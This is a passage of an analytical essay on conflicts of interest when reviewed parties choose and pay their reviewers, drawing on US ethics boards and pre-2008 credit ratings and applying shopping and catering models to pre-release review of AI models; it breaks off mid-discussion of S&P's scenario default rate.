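# When the reviewed party chooses and pays its reviewer: evidence from ethics boards and credit ratings, and its use for AI release review

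## How reviewed parties came to choose and pay their reviewers

Before a company can sell certain products or run certain studies, an outside body has to judge them. In several fields, including the ethics review of medical research in the United States, the party under review chooses that body and pays its fee. In 1998 four medical centres in the New York area, including Mount Sinai and New York University's medical school, founded an organisation called BRANY to review trials that drug companies wanted to run at their hospitals. The centres already had their own ethics boards, but according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, those boards were often slow and costly, and the centres were having trouble attracting the drug companies' business. IFP gives speed and cost, not leniency, as the centres' motives, though a centre that wanted a more lenient reviewer could have done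 much the same thing.

A reviewed party in this position may hold three powers, which debates about conflicts of interest tend to run together. It may choose the reviewer, it may pay the reviewer, and it may suppress a verdict it dislikes. Each can exist without the other two. A plaintiff who may file a lawsuit in any of several courts has a choice of judges, but the state pays them and the ruling is public. A learner driver pays for the driving test, takes whichever examiner the test centre assigns, and cannot hide a failure from the licensing office. In England the local council inspects restaurant kitchens at public expense, and an owner with a poor hygiene rating may leave the sticker out of the window. (The council still puts the rating online, so this is a weak form of suppression.)

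HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), a report by the US health department's internal watchdog, describes how a drug company that funds its own trial can choose and pay the ethics board that reviews it. If the board finds fault with the research plan, the company can hire another board and need not mention the first board's objections. Some representatives of commercial boards told the inspectors that a federal rule should require disclosure of earlier objections. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, considered such a rule in its *Institutional Review Boards* (2002) and abandoned the plan in its *Institutional Review Boards* (2006).

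Forum shopping means approaching several possible reviewers and using the one that gives, or seems likely to give, the most favourable verdict. The term comes from lawsuits. Shopping does not require any reviewer to behave badly, because honest reviewers disagree and a company that can try several will sometimes find one that approves. In catering, by contrast, a reviewer loosens its own standard to win or keep a client. Capture is a lasting state in which a reviewer serves the interests of those it reviews. It can arise without fees, for example when a public inspector's staff hope for jobs in the industry.

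### Ethics boards, from hospital committees to companies

An institutional review board, or IRB, is the committee that must approve most US research on human subjects before it starts. It has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution that runs the board. The members read the research plan, the consent form and any advertisements for volunteers. They ask whether the expected benefits justify the risks, whether the form explains those risks clearly and whether the researchers will select subjects fairly. The board must review each approved study again at least once a year.

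US law requires this because researchers left to themselves had done serious harm. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis in hundreds of Black men at Tuskegee, Alabama. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the men with syphilis were not offered it until a press article exposed the study in 1972, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher had already described 22 ethically doubtful American medical studies. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, which required institutions seeking health department money for research on people to set up a review board. In 1981 the FDA issued its own rules, which cover trials of drugs and medical devices regardless of who funds them.

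The 1974 system was designed for researchers in hospitals or universities, where a committee of colleagues could review their work. The FDA's rules also covered doctors who tested new drugs on patients in private practice and had no such committee. Commercial IRBs, businesses separate from the institution conducting the research, filled that gap. One dated from 1968, but at least ten of those that the HHS Office of Inspector General counted opened after 1980, and the FDA itself attributed the growth to its 1981 rules. Trials also grew from one hospital investigator and a few subjects to, in some cases, dozens of private practices, and manufacturers were reluctant to defend their plans before a separate committee at each site. According to GAO, independent boards reviewed 25 percent of investigational drug research in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021.

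Who chooses the ethics board depends largely on who funds the study. A sponsor of privately funded research has wide discretion. Academic investigators usually have almost none, since university policy sends them to the university's own board, which overhead charges on their grants help to fund. For federally funded studies at several institutions, rules in force since 2020 require a single board for all the US sites. The funding agency names that board or accepts one that the lead institution proposes. When the FDA proposed a single-board rule for the trials it regulates, it did not specify who should choose the board. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade association, asked the FDA to specify the sponsor. The right to choose matters more when each trial has one board, because there is only one reviewer to persuade.

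### Credit ratings, from the investor's subscription to the issuer's fee

A credit rating is an opinion, expressed as a letter grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Standard & Poor's (S&P) uses a scale from AAA down to D, which means the borrower is already in default. The division that matters most in law is between "investment grade" bonds, rated BBB− or higher, and "speculative" or junk bonds, rated below that.

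John Moody published the first ratings for general sale in 1909, in a manual on American railroad bonds, and investors bought the manual if they found it useful. In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds and used "recognized rating manuals" to determine which bonds were speculative. White (2013) argues in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* that this gave private opinions something like the force of law. State insurance regulators wrote ratings into their rules over the following decades, and federal pension regulators did the same in the mid-1970s. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission tied the capital that securities firms must hold to ratings from agencies it recognised, at first only Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Investors subject to these rules needed ratings whether or not they thought the ratings were any good.

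Between the late 1960s and the early 1970s, credit rating agencies moved from an investor-pays model, in which bond buyers bought the ratings, to an issuer-pays model, in which the borrower pays and the agency gives the rating to everyone for free. S&P began charging municipal borrowers in 1968. When a newspaper asked Brenton Harries, an S&P vice president, whether the fees might create a conflict of interest, he said no.

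White remarks that nobody has thoroughly explored why the agencies switched, and offers two likely reasons. The first is that cheap photocopying made it much easier for people to read a subscriber's ratings without paying, worsening what Darcy, in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Credit Crisis*, describes as the free-rider problem of a public good. The second is that regulation allowed banks and insurers to buy only bonds with suitable grades, so a borrower who wanted their money needed a grade and would pay for one. Accounts of the period often add the failure of the Penn Central railroad in 1970, which left holders of its short-term notes unpaid and gave sound borrowers a new reason to pay for proof of their soundness.

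The dates somewhat favour the explanation that photocopying led agencies to charge issuers. S&P began charging municipal issuers two years before Penn Central failed, so that default may have sped up the change but could not have started it. Regulation had created demand for ratings since 1936 without leading to issuer fees, and the rules of 1974 and 1975 arrived when the change was largely complete. The agencies probably needed to charge borrowers because of photocopying, and were able to because regulation had made borrowers willing to pay.

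Under Moody's original model, the borrower had none of the three powers. Issuer-pays gave it the power of payment, and White describes the worry that a borrower could threaten to take its business to another agency unless its grade improved. White notes that an agency could also threaten a borrower, by publishing a harsh rating nobody had asked for. The borrower's power of choice stayed fairly limited for ordinary corporate bonds, because borrowers usually sought ratings from both Moody's and S&P. Borrowers had more choice with mortgage securities. Darcy reports that the agency typically earned its fee for these only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes received a smaller payment for work on a rating that never appeared. A borrower could therefore reject an unwelcome grade before it became public, often at little cost.

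### Pooled loans and tranches

A mortgage-backed security is a bond whose payments come from a pool of home loans, often hundreds or thousands of them. Buyers cannot check each household's finances. They did not need to for the earliest such securities, from 1970, because a US government agency promised to cover any losses. Banks that later pooled loans without a government guarantee had to reassure buyers another way. They divided the pool into tranches with different priorities of repayment, and paid credit rating agencies to rate the tranches with higher priority.

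Suppose a bank pools 100 loans of $100,000 each, for a total of $10 million. It sells a senior tranche of $8 million, a mezzanine tranche of $1.5 million and an equity tranche of $0.5 million. Losses fall on the equity tranche until it is used up, then on the mezzanine tranche until that is used up, and then on the senior tranche. Leaving interest aside, suppose each default loses half the loan, or $50,000.

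| Defaults | Loss on the pool | Equity ($0.5m) | Mezzanine ($1.5m) | Senior ($8m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.5m | loses everything | repaid in full | repaid in full |
| 30 | $1.5m | loses everything | loses $1m | repaid in full |
| 50 | $2.5m | loses everything | loses everything | loses $0.5m |

The senior tranche is safe up to 40 defaults, even though many of the underlying loans may be poor. Its grade therefore depends on the agency's estimate of how many loans could default. An agency whose worst plausible case is 40 defaults can give AAA to $8 million of the bonds, while one whose worst plausible case is 30 can give it to $8.5 million of the same pool. AAA bonds carry the lowest interest rates, so the bank has a reason to prefer the more optimistic agency, whose estimate lowers the interest on an extra $500,000 of debt.

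### Release review of AI models

Release review is an assessment of an AI model before its developer deploys it or publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. A reviewer might test whether the model can help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, and whether its safeguards withstand deliberate attack. Outside testers already do some of this work, usually at the developer's invitation. The harm from a mistaken approval depends on the form of release. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can respond to a newly found danger by tightening filters, cutting off users or withdrawing the model. In an open-weight release, anyone can copy the weights and modify them, including by training away the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The harm then continues even after everyone has recognised the error.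 A mistaken refusal is easier to correct because it only delays the release, and the developer can still publish the weights later. Ethics boards and rating agencies can mostly limit the harm from a mistaken approval more easily. A board can halt a trial, and an agency can downgrade a bond, although the investors who already hold it bear the loss.

### The case for letting the reviewed party pay

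Payment by the reviewed party became common for ordinary reasons. A manufacturer profits from an approved trial and a borrower saves interest on a well-rated bond, so it seems fair that they, and not taxpayers, should pay for the review. A reviewer who depends on readers for income may also collect too little to do the work properly, because people can use its findings without paying. Barbara Ridpath of S&P told Alexander and Ahmad in 2007, in *Ratings under fire*, that because issuers pay, the agency can distribute its ratings free, and a small investor sees the same grade as a large bank.

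The other main attraction of commercial ethics boards is speed. Those interviewed by the HHS Office of Inspector General reported taking an average of about 11 days to reach a first decision, compared with about 37 at the academic centres it visited. Commercial boards hire members who agree to be regularly available, and one board met four times a week, whereas hospital boards rely on volunteers with other jobs. Both figures are self-reported, though, and some officials at the commercial boards said that drug companies' research plans arrive well prepared and need little revision, which would explain part of the gap. IFP adds that a board that sees hundreds of similar trials learns where the problems usually lie, and that an outside board does not have to judge its own employer's star researchers. The inspectors found that academic centres seeking research revenue could put pressure on their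 boards too.

Critics answer that the commercial boards have exchanged one conflict of interest for another. Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliot (2006), in *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?*, set out both sides of this dispute. In a later exchange, Lemmens and Elliott (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, argued that a for-profit board has a study's sponsor as its client, and that this is especially dangerous where regulation does not prevent forum shopping. One of their cases was a controversial study of an immunosuppressant drug in Montreal, which a for-profit board, IRB Services, had approved. Three members of that board, Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman (2006), replied in *Research Ethics Boards* that the company's owners have no vote, and that the members are outside consultants who are paid for their time and have no stake in the outcome. This is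 a reasonable safeguard against members voting for money, but it does less to address the conflict of interest of the company, which hires the members and depends on repeat business from sponsors.

A common fund that charged every sponsor and assigned the reviewers would address concerns about fairness and free riding equally well, so those concerns don't justify letting sponsors choose their reviewers. IFP makes a separate argument for choice. It proposes letting federally funded investigators use any board that meets federal requirements, and expects that boards would then compete on speed, clarity and rigour. Investigators and sponsors have obvious reasons to reward speed and clarity, but they have reason to reward rigour only if a lax approval would harm them later, for instance through a lawsuit or a regulator's refusal to accept the trial.

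## What economic theory predicts about shopping and leniency

When a company shops among honest reviewers and hides any refusals, its gain depends on how often the reviewers err and how many it can try. Suppose each reviewer wrongly passes a dangerous product 20 percent of the time, and reviewers err independently. The chance that three reviewers all refuse is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, so a company that tries all three has a 49 percent chance of at least one pass. With ten reviewers, the chance is 89 percent.

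Three reviews would protect the public better than one if the company had to publish every verdict and the majority decided. A dangerous product would then pass 10 percent of the time, about half as often as with a single review. If the company can hide refusals, the same three reviews make a wrong approval more than twice as likely as a single review does. Shopping also does some good, because honest reviewers sometimes refuse safe products. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 20 percent of them, letting the company try three reviewers cuts the share of safe products that nobody approves from 20 percent to 0.8 percent.

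### Honest reviewers and noisy scores

Many reviewers give a score or a grade instead of a simple pass. Suppose their scores are right on average, with bell-shaped errors of standard deviation s (the typical distance between a score and the truth). The best of several scores will then usually be too high. The table gives the average excess, first for independent errors and then for correlated ones.

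| Scores obtained | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 0.40s | 0.18s |
| 3 | 0.85s | 0.60s | 0.27s |
| 5 | 1.16s | 0.82s | 0.37s |

If r is the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). Reviewers who rely on similar data and methods tend to make the same mistakes, so a company gains less by trying another one. This does little to protect the public, because more reviews will not catch a mistake that all the reviewers share.

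The excess also grows in proportion to s, so shopping helps most when the product is hard to judge. Suppose a product deserves a score three points below the pass mark. If s is 2 points, one honest reviewer will pass it 7 percent of the time, and at least one of three will pass it 19 percent of the time. If s is 10 points, as it might be for a new and complicated product, these figures rise to 38 and 76 percent.

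Skreta and Veldkamp used this effect in a 2009 model to explain why inflated ratings appeared when they did. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone could not explain a bias that emerged only decades later. In their model, every agency gives an unbiased forecast, issuers choose which forecasts to publish, and buyers fail to allow for that choice. When a bond is simple, the agencies' forecasts are nearly the same, and an issuer gains little by shopping. As bonds become more complex, the forecasts differ more, until shopping for the best one becomes worthwhile. Published ratings then become too high on average, even though no agency has changed its behaviour.

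### When a reviewer gains by catering

A reviewer that caters to a client keeps the client's fees but risks its reputation. Suppose a reviewer has n clients, each worth the same amount F in future fees, and one of them brings a product that ought to fail. If the reviewer refuses, that client leaves and the reviewer keeps (n − 1)F. If it approves, there is a probability p that someone exposes the false verdict and every client leaves. Otherwise it keeps all n clients, so approval is worth (1 − p)nF on average. Refusal is the more profitable choice when

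(n − 1)F > (1 − p)nF, which simplifies to p > 1/n.

For a reviewer with two clients, honesty is therefore more profitable than leniency only if the chance of exposure is above 50 percent. The threshold falls to 20 percent with five clients and 1 percent with 100. Only a few developers make frontier AI models, so reviewers of those models would have few clients and a high threshold.

A reviewer with many clients can still have a financial reason to be lenient. If one client supplies 30 percent of its income, refusing that client a favour pays only if the chance of exposure exceeds 30 percent, however many small clients supply the rest. Clients may also want the same favour. If 20 of 100 clients would leave a strict reviewer, and it has to adopt one policy for all of them, strictness pays only if the chance of exposure exceeds 20 percent, the same threshold as for a reviewer with five clients.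 A scandal may not drive away every client, and if only half would leave, the threshold doubles.

Legal liability has the opposite effect. If a reviewer with five clients would also have to pay damages equal to five clients' fees, its threshold falls from 20 percent to 10 percent. Before the crisis, US rating agencies had little to fear from such lawsuits because they usually persuaded courts that ratings were opinions protected as free speech.

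### Trusting buyers and competition

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which rating agencies can cater to issuers and issuers can shop for ratings. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability d. The agency sets its fee and then analyses the investment, identifying its type correctly with probability e, which lies between one half and one. It shows the issuer its proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published.

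Some of the buyers are sophisticated and understand the agency's incentives, though they can't see its analysis. The others trust any rating they see, and if they see none, they still believe the odds are even. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the trusting buyers might be pension fund managers, whose pay may depend only slightly on how their investments perform.

No issuer will pay to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. If its analysis points to a bad investment and it reports a good one anyway, the probability that a default exposes it is e × d, and if exposed it loses all its future profits. The agency therefore inflates the rating if its fee is larger than e × d times those profits. This is the same 1/n condition as before, except that n is now the agency's future profits divided by the fee.

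Suppose e is 90 percent and the agency's future profits are worth ten fees. Honesty is then more profitable if the chance of exposure is above 10 percent. When bad investments default 20 percent of the time, the chance of exposure is 18 percent and the agency is honest. In a boom, when they default only 5 percent of the time, the chance of exposure falls to 4.5 percent and the agency inflates its ratings. Booms may also increase the number of trusting buyers, which raises the fee an issuer is willing to pay for a good rating. An agency that inflates its ratings leaves the market worse off than it would be with no agency, because trusting buyers purchase too much of every investment and the high prices drive sophisticated buyers away.

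Bolton and colleagues also found that competition between agencies can do harm. If an honest agency is right 80 percent of the time, a bad investment has a 20 percent chance of a good rating from one agency, but a 36 percent chance of at least one good rating from two. The issuer publishes only the good one and exploits the trusting buyers. A market with one honest agency is therefore more efficient than a market with two, even though two analyses contain more information.

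The effect of competition on catering is less clear. A rival drives down the fee, which weakens the temptation to inflate ratings, but it also reduces the future profits an agency would lose if buyers caught it. In a two-period version of the model, these effects cancel out, so a single agency and two competitors inflate under the same conditions, and the additional shopping makes having two worse. If future profits do not adjust in this way, two competitors may stay honest where a single agency would inflate, and buyers are then better off with two. But this can happen only if few buyers are trusting.

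These results depend on the issuer's power to suppress a rating. If the law required every issuer to buy ratings from both agencies, neither agency would have a reason to inflate, the issuer could not shop, and investors would benefit from both analyses. Bolton and colleagues also consider a fee paid before the analysis begins. This removes the agency's reward for giving a good rating, but the issuer can still suppress a bad one, so they would combine the fee with automatic publication. Because an agency that has already been paid may work less carefully, they also want a regulator to oversee the agencies' methods.

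An issuer may get around an honest and perfectly accurate agency by redesigning the product. In an extension of the model, an issuer that receives a bad rating divides the investment into tranches, keeps the junior one, and makes the senior one just safe enough to earn a good rating. Trusting buyers then overpay for it. This result depends on rather special assumptions, namely that every buyer is trusting and that issuers create tranches only to please buyers. But in other fields too, a company that knows exactly where a reviewer's threshold lies can aim for it.

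### Reputation and complex products

Rating agencies usually argue that they cannot risk lax ratings because their business depends on their reputation. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested this argument in a model of a single agency whose reputation depends on its record. They found that the argument holds only if a large enough share of the agency's income comes from sources other than complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency will be lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates its ratings every time.

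The 1/n condition helps explain why other income matters. Ratings of ordinary company bonds bring in income that an agency could lose if its leniency were exposed, but they add little to the temptation to be lenient. If complex deals bring in 20 percent of the agency's income, and their issuers would all leave a strict agency, being strict is more profitable when the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. If complex deals grow to 60 percent of income, the threshold rises to 60 percent.

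More surprisingly, a better reputation can lead to worse ratings. This is probably because buyers pay more when they believe a rating, so a respected agency can charge more for an inflated rating than an agency that buyers already doubt. Bolton and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which an agency builds its reputation with accurate ratings and later exploits it. If this is right, buyers can learn rather little from a long clean record about how a reviewer will behave when a lucrative new line of business appears, especially one in which mistakes take years to show.

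### When the approval has legal value

In the models so far, a high rating is valuable because someone believes it. But banks and insurers also needed high ratings to satisfy their regulators, and those ratings did not have to be believable. *Rating agencies in the face of regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models a rating agency in a market where bond buyers are fully rational but gain a regulatory advantage from holding highly rated bonds. If this advantage is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and rates everything highly. The buyers know that the ratings are uninformative but are still willing to pay for the advantage.

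For example, suppose an agency can rate 100 bonds, 50 of which are safe. Accurate ratings are worth $10 million to buyers after the cost of the analysis, and each AAA rating saves a bank b in regulatory costs. If the agency can charge for all these benefits, it earns $10 million plus 50b by rating accurately and 100b by rating every bond AAA. Rating every bond AAA is therefore more profitable once b exceeds $200,000.

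If the advantage is smaller, the agency still does some analysis, and its ratings may be more or less informative than they would be without the regulation. Complex bonds are more vulnerable because they cost more to analyze. *Seller paid Ratings* (2022) cites Opp, Opp and Harris for the argument that regulation based on ratings may have worsened the agencies' conflict of interest.

Reputation offers little protection here, since the customers want the inflated rating and have no reason to punish the agency for it. The problem may be worse for ethics boards. A sponsor needs a board's approval to run its trial, and the approval is just as useful if the board has barely read the research plan.

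### The case that reputation, informed buyers or disclosure removes the bias

In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley defend the reputation argument with a model in which an agency's concern for its reputation leads it to give sound ratings even though issuers pay for them. They think regulators' reliance on ratings has probably distorted them more than payment by issuers has. But they accept that some distortion will always remain, because an issuer doesn't have to disclose a rating it has bought.

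Reputation can deter catering, since buyers have a reason to abandon an agency that lies to them. It does much less to deter shopping. When an issuer shops, every agency gives its honest opinion and the issuer chooses among those opinions, so buyers who later feel deceived have no dishonest agency to abandon.

Even against catering, reputation works only if buyers can tell a dishonest rating from an unlucky one. Bolton and colleagues assume that buyers can always do this after a default, but call the assumption "somewhat extreme". In practice, an agency can blame a default on bad luck or a faulty model, so its dishonesty is less likely to be exposed. Active trading in a bond's risk may make exposure more likely, because a falling price can reveal a poor rating long before default.

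The incentive to protect a reputation also changes over time. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, ratings are likely to be less accurate when fees are high, defaults are rare and analysts are hard to keep, all of which are typical of a boom. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017), in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, point out that an agency may want investors to think it tough and issuers to think it lenient, so it isn't obvious whose good opinion it will try to win. They also find that competition gives an agency more reason to worry about how its reputation compares with its rivals', but lowers its fees, so it has less to lose if its reputation suffers.

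Another reply is that buyers can allow for the bias. Suppose half of all products are dangerous, and an honest reviewer passes 80 percent of the safe ones and 20 percent of the dangerous ones. Among products that pass a single review, 20 percent are dangerous. If companies can try up to three reviewers and publish only a pass, that share rises to 33 percent. A buyer who knows how companies behave will assume 33 percent and pay less, so on average companies don't fool buyers.

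Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, examined a market in which all buyers reason this way and all agencies are honest, and found that shopping still did damage. In one outcome, an issuer that receives a high rating sometimes buys a second and hides it if it is low. A buyer who sees one high rating can't tell whether the issuer is hiding a low one, and so pays a price between what the bond would be worth in each case. An issuer with a hidden low rating knows that its project will probably lose money, but can still profit by selling it at this price. Buyers pay the right price on average, but some bad projects go ahead that honest disclosure would have stopped. Issuers also waste money on additional ratings, which benefits the agencies.

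Real buyers may also not be this astute. Lynch (2009), in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*, accepts that further regulation of the agencies might be unnecessary if investors could fully discount biased ratings, but cites considerable evidence that many cannot. Even if they could, discounting would protect only the people who set the price, not a volunteer in a badly designed trial or a bystander harmed by a dangerous product.

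Full disclosure is a better answer to shopping. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, buyers only need to know which agencies an issuer has approached. If they know that a company consulted two reviewers but it shows them only one pass, they will conclude that the other reviewer refused. With the error rates above, one pass and one refusal cancel out, so buyers again see a 50 percent chance that the product is dangerous. The company gains nothing by hiding the refusal, so it may as well publish everything. The bias then disappears, even though no rule requires the company to publish a rating.

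Rating agencies are unlikely to disclose their contacts with issuers voluntarily. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, voluntary disclosure failed under many conditions because an agency could charge more for a rating that the issuer was free to hide. A regulator would therefore probably have to require disclosure. The rule would also have to cover informal conversations, in which an analyst might indicate the likely rating before anyone had formally asked for one. Even then, a company that can predict which reviewer will be most lenient may approach only that one, so the rule would reveal no refusals by other reviewers.

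Disclosure also does not prevent catering, where reviewers relax their standards to keep a client. If two reviewers have both done this, publishing both verdicts only makes the product look safer than it is.

### Telling shopping from catering

The models rest on different assumptions about reviewers and buyers, and each of them would leave a somewhat different pattern in the data.

| Model | Are the reviewers honest? | What do the buyers understand? | What the data should show |
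|---|---|---|---|
| Skreta and Veldkamp | Yes | They overlook the issuer's choice of which ratings to publish | Bias grows with complexity, but published and hidden ratings together are right on average |
| Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015) | Yes | They expect shopping but can't see whom the issuer approached | Buyers pay less for a bond with only one rating, and the bias ends once contacts are public |
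| Bolton and colleagues | Only if the fee is smaller than the expected loss of reputation | Some see through the ratings and others trust them | More bias in booms and for large clients |
| Mathis and colleagues | Only if enough income comes from other work | They judge the agency by its record | Bias rises with the share of income from complex products |
| Opp, Opp and Harris | Only if the regulatory advantage is small enough | They know a rating may be empty but want the advantage | Bias is greatest where a high rating brings the largest regulatory advantage |

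*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) proposes two ways to tell shopping from catering. One is to compare products that have one published rating with products that have two. Suppose every issuer consults two honest agencies and hides any refusal. With the error rates used above, 6 percent of the products with two passes are dangerous, against 50 percent of those with one. Under shopping, products with two ratings should therefore perform much better. If both agencies cater, a second rating is no further evidence of safety, so the difference should disappear.

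This comparison has a weakness, because issuers decide how many ratings to publish. An issuer with a doubtful product might seek a second rating because buyers are nervous, which would make products with two ratings look worse even if the agencies were honest. A large number of published ratings does not rule out shopping either. Sangiorgi and Spatt show that the chance to hide a bad rating encourages issuers to buy more ratings, some of which will be good enough to publish.

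The other method is to check whether an agency keeps to its own standards. Agencies published the methods they used to rate pooled loans, so a researcher can calculate the rating an agency's own model implied and compare it with the rating the agency gave. An honest agency's ratings should not depend on its rival's views, so if an agency rates bonds above its own model's result mainly when a rival's assumptions are more lenient, it is probably catering. It might instead have had good information that its model left out, but then the bonds it favoured should later have done well. Griffin and colleagues therefore also compared these adjustments with later downgrades.

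Researchers who cannot see a reviewer's model can look for cases in which the reviewed party has no opportunity to shop. Bolton and colleagues point to ordinary company bonds, nearly all of which are rated by both Moody's and S&P. Issuers of these bonds can hardly hide the less favourable rating, so any leniency is more likely to come from the agencies themselves. A better test would assign reviewers at random and have someone else repeat their measurements. Shopping could not then affect the results, and a reviewer that was still too lenient would have to be careless, mistaken or serving somebody's interests.

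## Structured finance ratings before 2008: what the data and documents show

In 2007 and 2008 Moody's downgraded tens of thousands of tranches of pooled debt, nearly a third of which had started with its top grade. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) traces 64 percent of the downgrades to pools of first mortgages and home equity loans. The downgrades of 2008 averaged 5.6 notches (a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from AA to AA−). By comparison, in the recession of 2001 and 2002 Moody's downgraded 30 percent of ordinary company bonds, by an average of only 1.8 notches.

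Issuers pay for the ratings of company bonds too, so payment alone cannot explain the difference. Arrangers of structured deals had more freedom to choose an agency, and they could redesign the product until it got the rating they wanted. Pooled mortgages were also newer and harder to model than company debt, and researchers still disagree about how much of the failure was honest error.

The heaviest losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of bonds or loans divided into tranches. In the boom years many CDOs bought tranches of mortgage securities, so their own tranches were claims on other tranches. According to Benmelech and Dlugosz, such CDOs accounted for $218 billion of the $520 billion that financial institutions had written down by February 2009.

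### How an arranger obtained a rating

The arranger, usually an investment bank, started with a proposed pool and set of tranches. The agencies let arrangers use their rating software for free, so an arranger could do much of the work before contacting anyone. Griffin and Tang (2009), in an early version of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, note that arrangers therefore often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating.

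The bank then sent an outline of the deal to a business manager at one or more agencies. The business manager passed it to a manager of analysts, and the two decided whether to rate it. Fons (2008), who left Moody's in August 2007 after 17 years, most recently as managing director for credit policy, described the industry to Congress in *Testimony of Jerome S. Fons*. According to WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*, he testified that issuers would invite the agencies to preview the pool and give a preliminary view. At that point the bank knew roughly how much of the deal each agency would rate AAA but had not committed to any of them.

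A bank that wanted a larger AAA tranche could dispute the analyst's assumptions, add protection to the deal, or go to another agency. S&P and Moody's did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but the banker talked to both. Griffin and colleagues report that bankers might selectively pass on one agency's preliminary view to the other. A banker had reason to tell S&P about a generous indication from Moody's, but not about a strict one.

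Banks had less freedom to choose between agencies as the sale approached, because prospectuses typically made the sale conditional on particular grades from particular agencies. One CDO, Independence III, could sell its senior notes only if S&P rated them AAA and Moody's rated them Aaa, its equivalent. If a named agency then refused to give the required grade, the bank had to change the tranches. Shopping for ratings was therefore most useful early, when an agency had given only an informal opinion and nobody outside knew of it.

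After the agency's rating committee approved the grades, the bank priced and sold the notes. Often the pool was still incomplete, so the analyst had rated it on its projected characteristics, and the CDO's manager bought the remaining assets after the sale with the investors' money. A separate surveillance team at the agency then monitored the deal.

According to Griffin and colleagues, the fee for rating an average-sized CDO was usually about $500,000, and the agency earned most of it only if it issued the rating. The grade was worth far more to the bank. Griffin and Tang estimate that rating an average CDO's senior notes AAA instead of BBB added about $94 million to their value.

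### Did tranches with one rating do worse?

If issuers shop for ratings but agencies don't cater to them, tranches with a single published rating should turn out worse than tranches with several. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this on 30,499 tranches, mostly of mortgage and home equity securities, that 534 CDOs held as collateral. They compared each tranche's rating at issue with its rating in January 2008.

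| Ratings at issue | Number of tranches | Share downgraded by January 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,858 | 12.8% |
| Two | 17,927 | 16.2% |
| Three | 8,187 | 21.8% |

These raw figures are evidence against the shopping theory, but they compare different kinds of assets. About three quarters of the tranches with three ratings were home equity securities, which did especially badly, while about three quarters of those with one rating were other residential mortgage securities. When Benmelech and Dlugosz compared tranches of the same type and year, those with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three, and 7.5 points more likely than those with two. Among AAA tranches they found a gap of 13.8 points, but it shrank to 7.7 points and was no longer statistically significant when they changed the comparison group. Tranches with three ratings also did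 slightly worse than those with two, which the shopping theory does not predict.

S&P had issued about 70 percent of the single ratings, and the tranches that only S&P had rated were the most likely to be downgraded. Its model for CDOs of company debt shows how an honest but lenient method can attract business. The model assumed that companies in different industries default independently. Analysts at Wachovia Securities called this assumption "outdated and implausible" in 2005, and were not surprised that S&P dominated that part of the market. When S&P revised its criteria that December, it placed tranches from 18 deals on a watch list, and only S&P had rated 14 of those deals. Mark Adelson, then at Nomura Securities, concluded that their issuers had probably shopped for the rating.

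Griffin and colleagues reached the opposite result for CDOs themselves. They examined 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, with $1.8 trillion of AAA notes. Investors demanded a yield about 4 or 5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher when only one of the two main agencies, Moody's and S&P, had rated a deal, evidently because they suspected ratings shopping. On an average deal, 4 basis points were worth about $1.5 million to the issuer, three times the typical rating fee.

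The investors' suspicion was misplaced. Compared with deals rated by both agencies, deals rated by only one had roughly a third of the odds of an "event of default", a formal breach of the deal's terms such as a missed interest payment. An event of default is a better measure than a downgrade, which is only the agency's later opinion. The result suggests that the second AAA added little evidence of safety, as one would expect if both agencies were catering.

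The two studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked at the securities inside CDOs and stopped in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades. Griffin and colleagues looked at the CDOs' own notes and followed their ratings until June 2010. Their result also held when they kept only CDOs of asset-backed securities, the kind whose contents Benmelech and Dlugosz had studied. The longer study therefore deserves more weight for CDOs. However, only about 11 percent of its deals were rated by just one of the two agencies, and those deals may have differed in ways its controls missed. Shopping may still have affected the mortgage securities inside them.

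Even there, shopping that left a tranche with one rating can explain very little of the collapse. An extra downgrade risk of 6.1 percentage points across 1,858 tranches comes to about 113 downgrades, or 2 percent of the 4,938 downgrades in the sample. Even if shopping had caused every downgrade of a tranche with one rating, it would account for less than 5 percent of the total. More than 80 percent of the tranches had two or three ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz accept that these figures do not rule out a larger effect, because an arranger who threatens to drop one of two agencies may get lenient ratings from both.

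### When agencies departed from their own models

To size a AAA tranche, S&P simulated defaults in the pool and calculated a "scenario default rate", or SDR. This is the default rate that the pool should reach or exceed only with some very small probability D:

Pr(default rate ≥ SDR) = D
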